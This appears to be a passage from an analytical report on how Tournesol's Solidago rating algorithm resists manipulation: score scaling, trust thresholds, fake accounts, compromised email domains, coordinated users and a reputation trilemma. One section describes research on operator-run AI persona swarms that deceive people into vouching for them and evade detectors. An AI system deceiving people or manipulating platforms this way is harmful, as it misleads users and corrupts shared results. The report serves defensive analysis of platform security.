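The software also uses trust scores to make personal scores comparable before combining them. This step is needed because a personal score only shows how a video compares with others that the same person has judged. Someone who compares only excellent lectures will give some of them low scores, while someone who compares mostly poor videos may give a mediocre one a high score.

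The software corrects for this by comparing two people's scores on videos they have both scored. If Alice scores two videos 1 point apart and Dan scores them 2 points apart, this suggests that Dan's scores should be halved. If his halved scores are still 0.5 higher than Alice's on the videos they share, the software lowers all of Dan's scores by 0.5. It combines many such comparisons to find the correction for each person.

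Mehestan, the method that Tournesol adapted for this, originally compared every contributor with every other. For 7,000 contributors that means about 24.5 million pairs of people, and for each of them the software has to go through all the pairs of videos that both people have scored. This was too slow for frequent updates. It was also inaccurate, because people who had scored only a few videos had little in common with most others, so their scale depended heavily on the few people they overlapped with.

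Tournesol therefore lets a small group set the scale. Under the 2023 rules, the group is the 100 contributors who have compared the most videos among those with a trust score of at least 0.1. The software first puts these 100 on a common scale and then fits everyone else to them. That leaves fewer than 5,000 pairs of contributors within the group and about 690,000 between the group and everyone else.

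Members of this group have much more power over the scale than their voting rights would give them. Hoang and colleagues write that they "favor the accuracy of score scaling over security" because Tournesol has few active contributors and scaling "does not seem too critical". They have a point, since the limit of 0.1 × $W$ on a video's score holds even if someone badly distorts the scale. But unlike a dishonest vote, which affects one video, a dishonest scale-setter can affect other people's scores across the whole platform and so change the order of videos within the limits.

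The trust requirement of 0.1 is also low. Bob meets it with his single vouch, though he would lose his place if Alice vouched for Carol as well. Alice could get more accounts past the requirement by creating fake ones that vouch for one another. Four of them would each score just above 0.1, but a fifth would bring them all just below it. Solidago's current documentation keeps the default maximum of 100 people but lists a minimum level of activity instead of a minimum trust score. Under the 2023 rules, an attacker would need several dishonest pretrusted contributors to take a large share of the 100 places. Each fake account would also have to compare more videos than the volunteers it displaced, but a simple script could make those comparisons.

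## How well the protections hold

### A simulated attack

In September 2024, Hoang and colleagues published a simulation of attacks on Solidago. Each run had 30 users and 50 items. Honest users broadly agreed on which items were good, while attackers judged against that consensus and vouched for one another. The researchers varied the chance that a user was honest (1%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100%) and $L$, the setting that limits how far one vote can move a score (0.1, 0.3, 1 or 3). They ran each combination 100 times, with randomly generated users, items and comparisons each time, and measured how closely Solidago's global scores correlated with the true ones.

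A low $L$, which makes the scores more resilient, helped when there were many attackers but reduced accuracy when there were few. The formula for the global score may explain this. If the people who rated an item have two votes in total, its score can reach at most 0.2 when $L$ is 0.1 and at most 6 when $L$ is 3. A low $L$ therefore stops two attackers from giving an extreme score to an item few people have rated, but it also stops two honest users from showing that an item is excellent rather than decent.

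Tournesol uses 0.1, the most resilient of the four values. The team also looked at how 0.05 and 0.2 would change the scores of real videos. With 0.2, three contributors could push a displayed score above 40. With 0.05, the team feared that only videos with very many contributors would stand out. Under the median formula, a video would need at least two contributors to be recommended with 0.2 and five with 0.05, compared with three at 0.1. The team may change the setting as Tournesol becomes more important.

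In the simulation, only honest users could be pretrusted, and they never vouched for attackers. Every attacker therefore had a trust score of 0, however many vouches the attackers exchanged. This means the simulation tests the overtrust allowance and the final median, but not the theorem that limits dishonest vouching.

Even these attackers can win if there are enough of them. If 15 of the 30 users are honest, three of those are pretrusted, and everyone rates the same item, the attackers get 27% of the voting weight, ignoring vouches among honest users. If only six users are honest and one of them is pretrusted, they get 60%. At the 1% setting, about three quarters of the runs would contain no honest users, so no formula could recover an honest consensus from them.

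The simulation also combined scores with a median rather than the 20% quantile that Solidago adopted in 2024. The quantile makes it harder to promote a video and easier to demote one, so the results may not apply to the newer version.

### What deployment shows

Tournesol has run Solidago since September 2023, so the software works on real data, but this use does not test it against a determined attacker. A full calculation took 40 minutes in 2024, too long to repeat after every comparison. Hoang and colleagues did not systematically collect feedback from users, and they leave for future work the question of whether Tournesol changes what people watch.

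Nobody appears to have published evidence of an attempt to manipulate Tournesol, or an independent audit of its security. The protections may have deterred attackers, or Tournesol may be too small to attract them. A careful attack could also have gone unnoticed, especially if the attackers rated videos privately.

Few videos in the public dataset have enough ratings for the protections to work well. In one experiment, the team took the 484 videos that had at least 100 comparisons from at least 10 contributors. They varied the quantile used to combine scores, from 10% to 80%, and tracked how the ranking of a sample of these videos changed. Videos on politics and on divisive subjects such as meat consumption were among those that moved the most. Organised campaigns are likely to target the same videos, so the developers' choice of quantile matters most for the videos most likely to be attacked.

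### A compromised email domain

The most direct way around the protections is to obtain addresses at a trusted email domain. Suppose an attacker breaks into a university's mail system, creates 25 addresses and validates a Tournesol account with each. Each account starts with a trust of 0.8, so together they have 20, compared with 8 for ten honest verified contributors without vouches.

Neither the vouching theorem nor the overtrust allowance limits these accounts, because their trust comes from their email addresses. If all 35 accounts rate one video, the allowance even raises everyone's voting right from 0.8 to about 0.94. The attacker has 71% of the votes. If the fake accounts give the video very high scores and the honest contributors give it very low ones, the 2023 median produces a displayed score of about 81.

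The 20% quantile would stop this attack, because the attacker would need more than 40 accounts to outweigh ten honest opponents. But three fake accounts would be enough to bury a video with ten honest supporters.

The attacker could also use the 25 accounts to vouch for others. Each can add up to 3.2 to the trust of other accounts, so all 25 can add up to 80 if the attacker creates enough other accounts.

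If Tournesol's managers noticed the attack, they could take the university off the list. Without vouches, the 25 accounts would then fall to a trust of 0 and share an allowance of 2.8 votes, about 26% of the total on that video. But the university's genuine staff and students would also lose their pretrusted status.

### Real people acting together

The same arithmetic applies if the 25 accounts belong to real employees whose university has asked them to promote its videos. Even perfect proof of personhood would not stop them, because each is a human with one account and so meets Tournesol's requirement.

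*With a Little Help From My Friends* (De Toni, Consonni and colleagues, 2026) suggests that small groups of real users can do a lot of damage to a recommender. The researchers studied a system that uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to limit how much unwanted content people see. They simulated coordinated users with data from Kuaishou, a large Chinese video platform. In the worst case, about 40 people, 1% of the users, reduced a standard measure of ranking quality by up to 20% for everyone else. Their clicks led the system to filter videos more strictly for all users and fill the gaps with videos people had already seen. This worst case assumes that the group knows the system's hidden estimates of which videos people will dislike.

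The group could not single out a category of videos for suppression, because the system counts how many videos people reject, regardless of category. Tournesol lacks this protection because its contributors choose which videos to compare, so a group can concentrate on one documentary. De Toni and colleagues reduced the damage by setting the filter separately for each user. Tournesol cannot do this with its global score, which is meant to be one public result for everyone.

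*Hijacking online reviews* (2026), a study of manipulated ratings, explains that fake profiles can distort a recommender's internal model of users and items, so that a few ratings have wide effects. For security reasons, Tournesol does not use a contributor's ratings to predict how that person would score other videos. Attackers can therefore influence only the videos they compare, apart from the effects of scaling.

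Indirect effects are harder to prevent. *Hijacking online reviews* cites earlier work in which a single malicious bot influenced a group's decisions through a recommender. On Tournesol, if attackers push a video above the recommendation threshold, it may attract honest contributors who then correct its score. A video kept below the threshold will probably attract fewer such contributors, which is another reason to worry more about attackers burying videos than promoting them.

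De Toni and colleagues cite a price of $0.80 to $3 for hiring 100 real users to interact with a profile, and note that platforms find such users harder to detect than fake accounts. Tournesol's overtrust allowance also protects against some hired people, because a hundred of them with Gmail addresses and no vouches would have to share it, just as a hundred fake accounts would.

Tournesol could not ban all coordination, because some of it is useful. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) found in simulations that users who deliberately interact with niche content could greatly improve recommendations for the people who like it, with very little loss of overall accuracy. A teachers' association that asks its members to rate good mathematics videos is also coordinating. Tournesol would have to tell useful campaigns from harmful ones by their purpose, which its formulas have no information about.

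### AI-run accounts and personhood credentials

AI makes it easier for one person to imitate such a group. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one operator could control thousands of AI personas that keep a consistent identity, adapt to the people they talk to and take part in online communities for long periods. Varied personas can evade older detectors, which look for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. The researchers mostly argue about what such swarms could do and do not test them on a platform like Tournesol.

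The email check should hold up fairly well, since a persona cannot get an address at a listed university just by being good at conversation. Its operator would have to break into an account or find an institution that gives out addresses carelessly.

Vouching is more exposed to deception, because people who know each other only online may honestly vouch for a fake persona after months of friendly discussion. Suppose one operator runs a hundred such personas, each vouched for by a different pretrusted contributor who has vouched for five accounts in all. The operator then gets a total trust of 6.4, nearly as much as eight pretrusted people. The vouching theorem does not limit how many contributors an operator can deceive. Tournesol could ask people to vouch only for those they have met in person, but this would exclude many genuine users.

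The overtrust allowance still limits personas without vouches, but it applies to each video separately. An operator could spread personas across thousands of rarely rated videos and use most of the allowance on each. Varied ratings would also make the campaign harder to find in the public data.

A personhood credential would let people prove that they are distinct humans without revealing who they are. It could supplement or replace the email check, and would most help real people who have only a Gmail address. Schroeder and colleagues support verified but anonymous posting, but warn that proof of being human "is no panacea". Millions of people online lack identification, biometric checks threaten privacy, and attackers can hijack verified accounts. Real-name rules can also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, who are some of the people for whom Tournesol offers private ratings.

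The researchers suggest periodic re-verification to limit hijacking and small subscription fees to deter bots. Re-verification would suit Tournesol, because a stolen university account would eventually lose its verified status. A fee would fit less well with its founders' objection to systems that favour the rich. Neither measure would stop people from renting out their credentials.

### Unrepresentative participation

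Even without an attack, the scores could mislead because the contributors are not typical of the public. In 2024, Hoang and colleagues still suspected large biases among contributors. One possible correction is to predict how non-participants would have voted, based on similar contributors. In practice, this would give more weight to votes from under-represented groups, which the team had already considered in 2021.

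The team warns that this would encourage malicious contributors to claim to belong to such groups. Suppose 90 men and 10 women rate a video, and Tournesol gives each group half of the total weight. Each woman's vote then counts nine times as much as each man's. A man who falsely registers as a woman gets about eight times his previous influence, rather than nine, because the women's half is now split among 11 people.

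The correction would also interfere with the limits on voting rights. If the total weight stayed at 100, each woman would have 5 votes. Under the median formula, a single woman could then raise a video's displayed score to 44.7, above the recommendation threshold of 20. Tournesol could avoid this by keeping each woman's vote at 1 and reducing each man's to 0.11, but then it would take at least 19 men to get a video recommended without any women.

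The software can record different types of vouch, so contributors could vouch that someone belongs to a particular group. This might be acceptable for gender or age, but doing it for religion, ethnic origin or political opinion would create a sensitive record that could put contributors at risk.

### The reputation trilemma

Some of these difficulties may affect every reputation system. Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no such system can have all three of the following properties:

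- It is general, meaning that it can evaluate any type of contribution.
- It is trustless, meaning that it does not depend on particular trusted parties.
- It is Sybil-resistant, meaning that nobody can gain an unfair advantage by using several identities.

They support this with three examples rather than a proof. A trusted authority can check identities and evaluate anything, but everyone has to rely on it. Cryptographic proofs need no authority, but they work only for contributions that a computer can verify, such as storage or computation. Feedback from other participants can cover any contribution without an authority, but people can manipulate it with fake accounts.

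Tournesol combines the first and third approaches. It needs generality because its contributors can judge any YouTube video, and no computer could verify whether a video deserves a larger audience. It gives up trustlessness because contributors have to rely on the managers' list of domains, on the institutions that issue the addresses, and on Tournesol's server to run the calculation correctly. The team hopes that contributors' computers could one day verify the calculation, which would remove the last of these dependencies but not the first two.

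Tournesol is only partially protected against fake accounts. Nasrulin and colleagues distinguish Sybil resistance from Sybil tolerance, which allows fake accounts but limits what an attacker gains from them. They define a system as Sybil tolerant if the reputation of the fake accounts, divided by the reputation the attacker earned from honest participants, stays below some constant however many fake accounts there are. LipschiTrust meets this condition with a constant of 4 when the attacker starts with one trusted account.

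Their experiments also suggest that letting old vouches expire could weaken protection against fake accounts. They used more than 150 weeks of interactions in MakerDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation. Weakening reputation along chains of feedback, as LipschiTrust already does, helped the system withstand fake accounts, but letting reputation fade over time made it less able to do so. The result might not apply to Tournesol's vouches, but the team would need to test any expiry rule before using it.

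### No guarantee for the whole system

Hoang and colleagues acknowledge having no end-to-end security guarantee. They prove limits for several individual steps, but these do not imply a limit on how far one person can move the final scores. For example, the guarantee for the global score assumes that everyone's personal scores stay the same while voting rights change. In practice, a new contributor can affect other people's voting rights and, through scaling, their scores.

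Suppose ten contributors with a trust of 0.8 and three with a trust of 0 have rated a video. Each has a voting right of about 0.83. If another untrusted account joins, it gets a voting right of 0.7, but the total stays the same because the allowance was already used up. The other thirteen contributors therefore lose 0.7 between them, which brings the total change in voting rights to 1.4. The newcomer could then move the score by up to 0.14 before conversion for display, twice what its own voting right alone would allow.

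This effect is still small, and the limit on the size of each video's score still holds. But a full guarantee would have to cover such effects at every step, including vouches that change many people's trust and dishonest scale-setters who change scores on many videos. The team leaves this to future work, noting that a guarantee must not reduce accuracy too much, and expects to keep updating the algorithms.
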